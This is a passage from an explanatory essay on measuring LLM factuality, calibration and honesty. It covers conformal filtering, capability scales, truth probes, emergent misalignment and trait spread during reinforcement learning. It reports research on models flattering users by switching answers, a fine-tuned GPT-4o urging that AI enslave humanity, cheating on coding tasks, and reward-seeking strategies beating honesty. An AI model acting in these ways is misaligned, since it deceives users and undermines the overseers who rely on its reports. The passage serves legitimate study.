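Language models often write answers several paragraphs long that mix true and false claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) notes that a single confidence score for the whole text can't show which claims are doubtful. Such a score has the same limitation within one answer as an average score has across many answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims. They had GPT-4 answer a question, split its answer into separate claims, and write five more answers to the same question. They scored each claim by how many of those five answers repeated it. For each answer in a set that people had already marked, they found the lowest cutoff that would leave only true claims. With 99 marked answers and a target of 80%, the method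 uses the 80th smallest of these cutoffs. By the same ranking argument as before, a new answer has at least an 80% chance of containing nothing false after the method removes every claim that scores below that cutoff.

They tried this on 50 questions from each of three datasets and marked the answers by hand. The share of answers with no false claims rose from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions people had typed into Google, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the filter removed a date of birth and three supposed nominations for a literary prize, but kept claims about his career at *The Globe and Mail*. For biographies, the improvement required removing about half of all the claims. The guarantee applies to the answer as a whole and on average over questions, so it doesn't give a probability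 for any one surviving claim.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) had GPT-3.5 write biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They found that the reliability of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter varied around its average depending on how many people viewed the subject's page. Their method guarantees the target rate within each specified group by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

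They also let the guarantee vary between answers. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee meant deleting almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Their method picks a level that should keep at least 70% of the claims and shows it to the user. In tests on medical questions, these levels were well calibrated. This seems more useful than a fixed 90%, since a user who sees 63% knows to check. Combining several ways of scoring claims also raised the share of claims that survived a 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%.

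### One threshold for eight subjects

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured how far individual subjects depart from the average. They used Google's open model Gemma-3 12B to write 300 texts on each of eight subjects, and aimed for 80% of the texts to contain no false claims after filtering. They compared a single threshold for all texts, a separate threshold for each subject, and an adaptive method that estimates how strict the threshold should be from the wording of each prompt, without being given its subject. The table gives the share of filtered texts with no false claims, averaged over repeated random splits of the data.

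| Subject | Single threshold | Adaptive threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |

With a single threshold, the average over the eight subjects is almost exactly the 80% target, but more than a third of the texts about artworks contain a false claim. The average distance from the target is 6.5 points with a single threshold, 0.9 with the adaptive method and 0.5 with separate thresholds. The adaptive method is more practical than separate thresholds because nobody has to sort new questions by subject.

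The adaptive method treated subjects more evenly without losing more correct claims, but both methods discarded most of the correct claims to meet the 80% guarantee. The single threshold removed 81.3% of them and the adaptive method 80.7%, and both left fewer than five claims per text. GPT-4o did the marking, so the guarantee applies to what GPT-4o would accept as true. When the researchers compared 40 of its labels with human judgements, most but not all of them agreed.

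Some loss is unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how often a system must decline to answer if its error rate μ is above the target α. The minimum share is

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

On the rare subjects in the earlier example, the system is wrong 41% of the time. To lower that to 10% among the questions it answers, it would have to decline at least 34% of all questions on those subjects. Declining 34% would be enough only if the system, using its confidence scores, declined only questions it would have answered wrongly. With less reliable scores, it would have to decline more.

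Removing individual claims can also damage an argument. If the filter deletes the third step of a proof, the fourth may no longer follow, even if it is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which claims depend on which to guarantee that the remaining steps still form a coherent argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this method requires knowing the true dependencies, which may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes drawing new answers from the model that are likely to meet the target, instead of cutting claims from a finished answer.

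### When new questions differ from the checked ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filters on models that had reference documents. At strict targets, the filters left many answers empty. The usual measure counts an empty answer as factual, so a filter can meet its target by deleting everything. The researchers recommend also reporting how many answers still have content and how many of those are free of errors. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) did this for AI agents that search for their own evidence. Stricter targets left fewer answers with any content, but the evidence fully supported a larger share of those answers.

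Chen and colleagues also tested cases that were not exchangeable with the checked ones. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most severely in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the checked set restored the target, but many more answers then came out empty. This repair also requires knowing roughly how many false claims to expect, which is the base rate the user was missing.

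Even small changes to a system can make its guarantees less reliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same but varied the numerical precision of each model's weights and the randomness of its word choices. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests with unchanged settings substantially overstated how reliable the guarantees would be after such a change.

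Kotte also applied thresholds from one dataset to another where the system's error rate was above the target. The guarantee failed in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that received the correct answer after every question certified none of the 16. The museum couldn't use such a monitor for the Indus seals, because nobody could supply the correct readings.

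## How AI reliability varies by domain and type of claim

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a small language model that scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with answer keys). All four supposedly tested mathematical reasoning, so a user could not have relied on any one score to predict how the model would do on the next mathematical question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, use these figures to show that a score depends on the questions as well as on the system. They rate each question by what makes it hard, then predict whether a given model will get it right. Elliott recommended a similar approach to the history of science, but AI researchers can test their predictions on thousands of marked answers.

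### Rating what a question demands

Each of their 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven measure general abilities, such as logical reasoning or finding the relevant detail in a long text. Five measure knowledge, with separate scales for natural science, formal subjects such as mathematics, applied subjects such as medicine and law, social science and the humanities, and everyday life. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten could answer a question at level 2, and one in 10,000 at level 5. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

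OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually count anything above 0.7 as good.

The researchers then gave all the questions to 15 models. For each scale, they worked out how a model's success rate falls as the demand rises, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it would get half the questions right. In Zhou and colleagues' example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but its score would drop below 40% if testers repeated each of the 699 hardest ones 500 times. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate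 at each level wouldn't change.

The 18 abilities together form an ability profile. The small DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on a benchmark whose typical question demands only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and 13.3% on one where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

Models also differ in their strengths. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that reason step by step before answering did better on logic and mathematics, even when they were small. A small reasoning model may therefore reason well but be poor at recalling the facts it needs.

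A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions differ mainly in how carefully the solver has to search through a patient's details. A hospital would therefore be wrong to treat the score as a measure of medical knowledge.

### Predicting success on one question

The researchers used the ratings to train an assessor for each model. This separate program takes the 19 numbers for a question and estimates the probability that the model will answer it correctly, before the model has tried. The assessor's AUROC is the chance that it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong.

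The table compares the assessors with other ways of predicting success, first on tasks the predictor had trained on, then on new tasks, and finally on new benchmarks. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the prediction uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The text of the question, read by a specially trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
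| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ratings for six kinds of task | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The assessors were also well calibrated. Their probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

Average accuracy scores 0.5 because it gives every question the same probability, so it can't separate likely successes from likely failures. GPT-4o answered 71% of all the questions correctly, but 27% on a chemistry benchmark and 99% on one about dates. A separate average for each benchmark would be a harder baseline for the assessors to beat, and would clearly score above 0.5 on familiar benchmarks, but it can't be calculated for a new benchmark until someone has marked the answers.

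The poor result for task types matters more for deciding how to divide up trust. Zhou and colleagues used six broad types, such as summarising, technical help and looking up information, and these predicted success less well than a single rating of overall difficulty. A finer classification might do better, but someone who sorts questions by type and ignores their difficulty will miss a lot of what can be predicted.

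Whether a model will answer a particular question correctly is often predictable, because many questions have a nearly fixed result for a given model. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) screened several benchmarks by putting 30 random questions from each to three models, ten times per question. On 28 of the 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, each model was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. A model that scores 85% on questions like these gets about 85% of them right almost every time and the rest wrong almost every time, so a user who repeats a question it got wrong will probably get another wrong answer. On hard olympiad mathematics, only nine of the 30 questions had such consistent results.

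On new benchmarks, the assessors' AUROC fell mainly for the models that reason step by step. It fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way. The researchers attribute the drop partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail.

All 15 models are now old, and the ADeLe Team, the group behind the study, acknowledges that much more powerful ones have appeared since. The results therefore support the method but don't show how predictable current models are. Two follow-ups extend the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces the rule of thumb about levels with estimates of how many people in the world could answer each question. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds measures of what systems tend to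 do, as opposed to what they can do.

### One factor behind many scores

The best statistical evidence for a global verdict comes from comparing models with one another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models accounts for about half of the variation, with every benchmark counting positively towards it. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that different benchmarks rank models similarly. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

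*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested whether AI models' scores on different evals are similar enough to predict. The researchers hid half of each model's scores and estimated them from the other half and other models' scores. Across 84 models, the median error was 7.6%.

This is good evidence for a limited global verdict. A buyer who has to choose between two models, and can't test either on the task in question, should expect the one with the better overall record to do better. But it doesn't follow that the better model is equally reliable at everything. Consider three imaginary models:

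| Model | Recalled facts correct | Forecasts correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% |
| B | 75% | 45% |
| C | 90% | 60% |

The models' scores on facts and forecasts are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Every model scores 30 points lower on forecasts than on facts, but the statistical analysis misses this gap because it measures how far each model is from the average on each test. Someone who believes C's forecasts because C is the best model will be wrong 40% of the time.

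The choice of models can also make the general factor look stronger. Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in age will rank in the same order on almost any test. The ADeLe Team adds that an ability can't show up as a factor if every model in the sample has it, or if none does. For example, if all current models were hopeless at deciphering ancient scripts, the analysis would not reveal it.

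Epoch AI also found a smaller second factor, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. High-scoring models are relatively good at multi-step computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics.

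If one ability underlies a model's performance across tasks, a better model should also be better at deciphering scripts. If developers have to work on each ability separately, progress on other tasks is much weaker evidence that a model can decipher the museum's seals.

### Facts, forecasts and confidence

More recent tests show large differences within single models. *RAP* (2026) asked AI agents for probabilities on questions about attention to research topics, including past and future changes. It graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On one set of questions about trends, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.187 for past changes and 0.261 for forecasts, so its forecasts were slightly worse than always answering 50%.

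The Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty, which depends only on how often the events happen, was 0.250 for both types of question. GPT-6 Sol's miscalibration was also nearly the same, at 0.016 for past changes and 0.017 for forecasts. But its discrimination, which measures how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't, fell from 0.078 for past changes to 0.006 for forecasts. A tester who checked only calibration would have found the model about equally good at both, although its forecasts contained almost no information. The three other models tested were also better at past changes than at forecasts.

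Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in calibration. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested how well models label texts for researchers. On one task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 83.6% of the time and Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 was right 82.4%. But Gemini's stated confidence was off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for Haiku. A user deciding which labels to check would have been better off with Haiku, even though it was slightly less accurate.

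*DecisionPivot* (2026) uses pairs of contrasting cases to test models that make decisions inside larger AI systems. One model, Perplexity Decider, got 97.5% of the pairs right on a set of policy cases but only 33.8% on a set about ranking cases by urgency. Two models with similar scores on the benchmark's reference questions, 57.0 and 54.4, got 70.1% and 44.2% of the main pairs right. The reference questions differ from the main ones in content and scoring, so pairing the cases may not explain the whole gap.

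Some apparent differences between domains may come from how the tests are scored. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on a cybersecurity benchmark when a program extracted the answer from the model's text, and 86.6% when the testers used the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Anyone who compared the lower figure with a medical score based on probabilities might wrongly conclude that the model was much worse at security than at medicine.

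These tests are narrow, and none measures factual accuracy by subject. The earlier comparison of Gemma-3's texts on eight subjects, in which artworks did worst and films best, comes closer, but it covered only one small, older model.

### A statistical measure of trust

An assessor uses only the question. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a measure that uses signals from inside the model as it answers.

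The method uses a small model, the student, and a larger one, the expert. The researchers use the expert's answers to thousands of questions to build a calibrator. For each token (a word or part of a word) the student writes, the calibrator estimates from the student's internal state how likely it is that the expert would have written the same one. The researchers combine these estimates with ordinary measures of the student's confidence to get 15 numbers for the whole answer, and they train a classifier to predict from these whether the answer is correct. After training, the method works without the expert or the right answer.

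They tried it on medical questions, mathematics problems and programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Guessing gives 0.5. With all 15 numbers, a simple classifier scored 0.78 on BF, between 0.66 and 0.84 on medicine depending on the student, and 0.65 or 0.71 on mathematics depending on how the researchers marked the answers.

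These scores come from repeatedly splitting the same collection of answers into training and test sets. When the researchers trained the classifier on one batch of mathematics problems and tested it on another, it scored 0.52 with one marking method and 0.50 with the second. The full set of 15 numbers was therefore close to useless on new problems in the same subject, though some of the numbers did better alone. The researchers attribute the low scores to a mismatch between the batches: with the second marking method, 29% of answers in the training batch were correct, compared with 72% in the test batch.

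Each new subject area and each new kind of model needs its own calibrator, and building the medical one took 12,369 questions with expert answers. Classifiers trained in one area sometimes worked in another, which suggests that some signs of error are common to several subjects, but the reverse transfer did not always work. A calibrator measures only how closely the student resembles the expert, so a mistake that both models make could count as a good sign.

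### Descriptions of the system's own reasoning

People also ask AI systems how they arrived at an answer. Suppose a model gives 85 as the sum of 47 and 38, then explains that it added the units and carried the one. Anyone can check the sum. The explanation is a claim about what happened inside the network, and the network could have produced it regardless of the method it used, because its training data contains many such explanations of addition. A perfect record on sums is therefore little evidence that the explanations are accurate, even though both concern the same arithmetic.

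Testers can check some of an AI's explanations of its answers indirectly, by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether it changes the answer, and looking for the hint in the explanation. If the hint changed the answer but the explanation leaves it out, the explanation is at best incomplete.

A system's statements about whether its own answer is correct are easier to check, since testers only have to mark the answer. Ermilova and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such statements tended to match the results, but found no correlation in their own tests on medical questions. They used small models, so larger ones may do better. Even so, users can't assume that self-assessments are informative in medicine just because they were informative elsewhere.

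The general-scales study also gives a reason for caution. One of its scales measures how much a question requires the solver to recognise the limits of its own knowledge. This scale contributed the most of the 19 numbers to the assessors' predictions, and models usually failed questions that rated very high on it.

### Questions without an answer key

Benchmarks contain only questions that a person or program can mark. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that have no objective right answer, call for long passages, or have several valid answers. These rules are sensible for a test, but they exclude much of what people ask AI systems, such as whether a business plan is wise or what an undeciphered text means. Forecasts are a partial exception, because testers can wait for the outcome.

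The museum could still ask GPT-4o to rate the Indus seal on all 18 scales and give the ratings to an assessor. The assessor would return a probability that looked no different from those it gives for school examination questions, but it would be based on the model's results on questions that people had already answered. The scales define a question's level by how many people could answer it, and as far as anyone knows, no one can read the Indus script.

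## Whether a model's honesty is one trait or many

Even if the museum can't test how well its system reads Indus seals, tests on Akkadian might show whether the system is honest, meaning that its output matches the information it has. That depends on whether one disposition governs everything the system states. If it has separate habits for separate situations, the tests will show only some of them. To find out, some researchers look inside models for a common signal of truth, while others train a model to behave differently in one area and see what happens elsewhere.

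### How a truth probe works

As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the list is 3,584 numbers long. To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false and save one layer's list for each statement, often the list for the last token. They then look for the weights that best separate the true statements from the false ones in the formula

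score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Each h is a number from the list, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as "true". Each list can be treated as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, and the weights define a direction in that space. True statements tend to lie further along this direction than false ones. To test how general this truth direction is, researchers keep the weights fixed and try the probe on statements from another domain.

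A probe this simple has to rely on what the model learned in training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC scores were 0.50 to 0.58, close to chance. With the model's real weights, all four scored 1.0.

At best, a probe detects what the model represents internally as true. If the model has picked up a common misconception, a good probe will probably label it true. Probes are therefore better suited to testing honesty than competence. When the model states a sentence that a probe labels false, its output may not match its internal information.

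### Seven tasks with little in common

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions and tested each probe on the other six. Two sets covered general knowledge, two came with passages to read, one covered biology, and two contained mathematics problems. They used three small models and had another language model mark the answers right or wrong.

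Probes trained on one set of general factual questions often worked on another, but probes for biology and mathematics mostly didn't carry over. Training on six tasks at once didn't solve the problem when the probe was tested on the seventh, and neither did using a more elaborate probe made of 16 small networks.

The researchers also compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5. Probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. When they forced each probe to use as few of the 3,584 numbers as possible, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different numbers.

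Someone who relied on these probes in a new domain could be badly misled. Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe that would accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the standard threshold, the probe accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but at least 69% on the worst fifth of tests. A more cautious version of conformal prediction, designed for several tasks, lowered the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

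These probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, so the experiment is mainly about signs of error. A model could have different signs of error in biology and arithmetic and still report them honestly in both. The models were also small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and size may matter. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. Their probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, although the standard for success was low, since any score above 0.5 counted.

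### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

A larger model gave a more complicated result. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and distinguished five types of truth:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, where one statement follows from others
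- fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring
- ethical, where the "true" statements describe conduct that people generally accept as right.

Probes scored above 0.95 within each of the five types. A probe trained on any one type also worked well on the other four, which is far better transfer than Azizian and colleagues found. The probes also worked on some earlier tests of deception, in which models lied to reach a goal such as concealing insider trading.

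The probes failed on two other datasets. For the first, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after adding a short biography in which the user claimed expertise (a doctorate in mathematics, say) and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. They compared these lies with cases in which the model was given the same question and biography but kept its original answer. Probes trained on the five truth types scored only about 0.55 at telling the two apart.

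For the second dataset, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because a true statement breaks this instruction, they counted true statements as lies. The ordinary probes again scored about 0.55. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

The second failure needn't worry most users, who want to know whether a statement is true, not whether it suits a role. The first is more serious, but only if the changed answer is a lie. A person who hears that a mathematician disagrees with them may sensibly change their mind. If something similar happened inside the model, its activity might represent the new answer as true, and a probe would be right to detect no lie. Retraction under pressure and genuine revision produce the same text, and the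 labels don't distinguish them.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, including flattery, and it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. The difference between the changed and unchanged answers was therefore detectable, whatever the right label for it is.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. A base model has learned only to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people like. The researchers trained probes on the truth types other than ethics and tested them on flattery. The probes scored 0.74 with the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, which is still too low to rely on, and 0.62 and 0.59 with the chat versions. So post-training seems to make a model's internal representation of flattery less like that of other falsehoods. The researchers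 suggest that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the internal change causes the flattery.

### How a probe can miss a general signal

Ying and colleagues point out that a failed transfer doesn't prove that the model has no general signal of truth. A small invented example shows why.

A hypothetical model's internal activity consists of just two numbers. The first is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, on any subject. The second is +3 for true statements about medicine and −3 for false ones, but on statements about law it is +3 or −3 regardless of whether they are true. A probe trained on medicine could reasonably give the second number three times the weight of the first, since its values for true and false medical statements are three times as far apart. On a true statement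 about law, the probe's score would then be 1 + 9 or 1 − 9, depending on the second number. The probe would be right only half the time, even though the first number alone would always give the right answer.

Training on several domains together helps because it penalises the probe for using numbers that work in only one of them. But a jointly trained probe can succeed even when the model has a separate signal for each domain and no general one. Suppose instead that truth in medicine affects only the first number, truth in law affects only the second, and in each case the other number stays at zero. A probe that adds the two numbers will then work in both domains. Azizian and colleagues' results look partly like this. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, but adding up the weights of the seven probes worked about as well.

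Ying and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by finding the best truth direction for all domains together, erasing it from the model's activity, and looking for the next best. The first direction was right between 85% and 100% of the time, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions and those that several domains shared, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to useless in the rest. In further tests, they found directions shared by some domains but not others. They conclude that truth directions lie on a spectrum from general to narrow and coexist in the same model.

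They also criticise the usual measure of similarity between probes. It gives equal weight to all 8,192 numbers in the 70B model's list, but in their data nearly all the variation lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can therefore look very different because of weights that hardly affect their scores. If a and b are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test data, the alternative is

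similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Part of that success is unsurprising, since a probe that scores answers much as a good probe does must also be good. The formula also needs a probe trained on labelled answers from the new domain, so the museum couldn't use it for Indus seals.

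### Reading a signal and changing an answer

To judge a model's honesty as a whole, we need a general signal that also influences what the model states. Ying and colleagues tested for this influence by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activity while it works and observing the effect on its answers. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured how strongly Llama 8B favoured the correct answer over a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name.

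Steering along domain-specific directions increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% on average. Steering along the general direction reduced it by about 7%, making the answers slightly worse, even though that direction could be read from the model's activity. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific directions, and that the specific ones influence the answers.

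The effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions because most came from factual statements and the questions were also factual. The general direction also included whatever distinguishes flattery, and steering along the flattery direction alone did even more harm. Still, the result is some evidence against a single internal control for honesty, at least in a small model.

The museum could train a probe on its checked Akkadian translations and apply it to the sentence about the seal, but it would be hard to know which of these domains the seal resembles. If producing a reading is like recalling a fact, the probe might work on the new sentence. But if the system produces a fluent reading because people rewarded plausible answers in training, the case may be closer to flattery, where probes trained on facts did little better than chance.

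### Bad conduct that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) several existing models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment and published a later version of the work in *Nature* in January 2026.

Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that OpenAI's original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned version gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original 0%. Some of these misaligned answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice.

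*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear in control experiments where Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. So neither further training nor insecure code was enough by itself to cause the effect. It seems to have mattered that the examples showed an assistant giving people insecure code without a good reason.

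This is evidence of something broader than a habit of writing bad code, but the resulting trait is very inconsistent. The fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to about four in five of the selected questions. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being bad, someone who asked three questions would get no bad answers about half the time.

According to Nature Asia's English notice on the paper, it was still unclear in January 2026 how the behaviour spreads. One explanation is that the fine-tuning makes the model adopt a generally harmful character, which then shapes its answers on other subjects. A later study may explain why fine-tuning would produce a general change rather than a narrow one. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog summary of that study, reports that the general solution was more stable than the narrow one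 and fitted the training examples better. It also reports that AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments failed to predict the result.

### Good conduct spreads too

OpenAI researchers have since tried to produce the opposite effect with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with equal computing power, using 95% of it on the same standard data for both. For the remaining 5%, one model received more of the standard data, and the other received health conversations in which the grader rewarded good conduct, such as retracting a medical claim that the model couldn't verify.

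The first model improved on 17 evaluations that had nothing to do with health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. In a broader experiment with conversations from twelve domains, conduct improved on 44 of 53 evaluations that weren't part of the training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Scores fell significantly on three. The model trained across many domains also kept more of its good conduct than the comparison model when the researchers later trained both to give unsafe medical answers.

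These results count against a simple rule that bad traits spread in training and good ones stay where developers put them. But they don't mean that a user who sees good conduct in one domain should expect it everywhere. The researchers knew why the model behaved well on health questions, because they had rewarded good conduct there. A user who sees another model behave well on health questions doesn't know whether the cause is a general trait or a rule that applies only to medicine.

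A comparison of released models is more relevant to that user but less encouraging. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how similarly different alignment evaluations, on subjects such as factuality, flattery and cheating, ranked OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but far below the median of 0.68 between Epoch AI's capability benchmarks from different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, whichever of two models scores higher on one capability benchmark will also score higher on another about 75% of the time. For two alignment evaluations, the figure is about 54%.

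The older models in Epoch AI's data may account for part of the gap. The researchers' own measure of good conduct across several traits also correlated strongly with some alignment evaluations, at 0.85 with a factuality evaluation and 0.84 with a deception benchmark, although its average correlation across all the evaluations was only 0.25. So tests related to honesty may have more in common than alignment tests in general do. But a model's low rate of flattery gives a buyer little reason to assume that it also rarely cheats.

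### Why traits spread in training

A trait can become more common even if nobody rewards it. Suppose a model produces 100 answers to mathematics problems, half of them in a confident tone. Of the 50 confident answers, 30 are correct, but only 20 of the other 50 are. If training reinforces all the correct answers equally, 60% of the reinforced answers have a confident tone, even though the grader checked only the mathematics.

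Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. If z is the trait (1 for confident, 0 for not) and w is success, then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w + transmission

The covariance measures how far the trait and success vary together, and the transmission term measures how the trait changes as it passes from one generation to the next. In the example, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the average success is 0.5. With no transmission term, the share of confident answers rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

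*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of this equation on features of a model's internal activity. The researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, which removed the transmission term. Over 20 rounds of training, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature changed, but the size and course of the change varied. The experiment used only mathematics problems, so it doesn't show that a trait that spreads there will also appear in answers about history.

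Teun van der Weij and colleagues have a similar aim in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause instead of only correcting the resulting behaviour.

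Training on varied tasks may favour general traits over narrow ones. A model that practises a single task can rely on a habit that suits only that task. When it practises a thousand, each narrow habit is reinforced only by its own task, while a strategy that works on all of them is reinforced by every one. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model in which enough variety can make the general strategy dominant, even if it starts out very rare. The toy model can't show how much variety a real model would need.

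Developers want the general strategy to be honesty, but in the toy model it is to work out what earns reward and do that. This strategy scores at least as well as honesty whenever a grader makes mistakes.

### Keeping a promise when the grader cares

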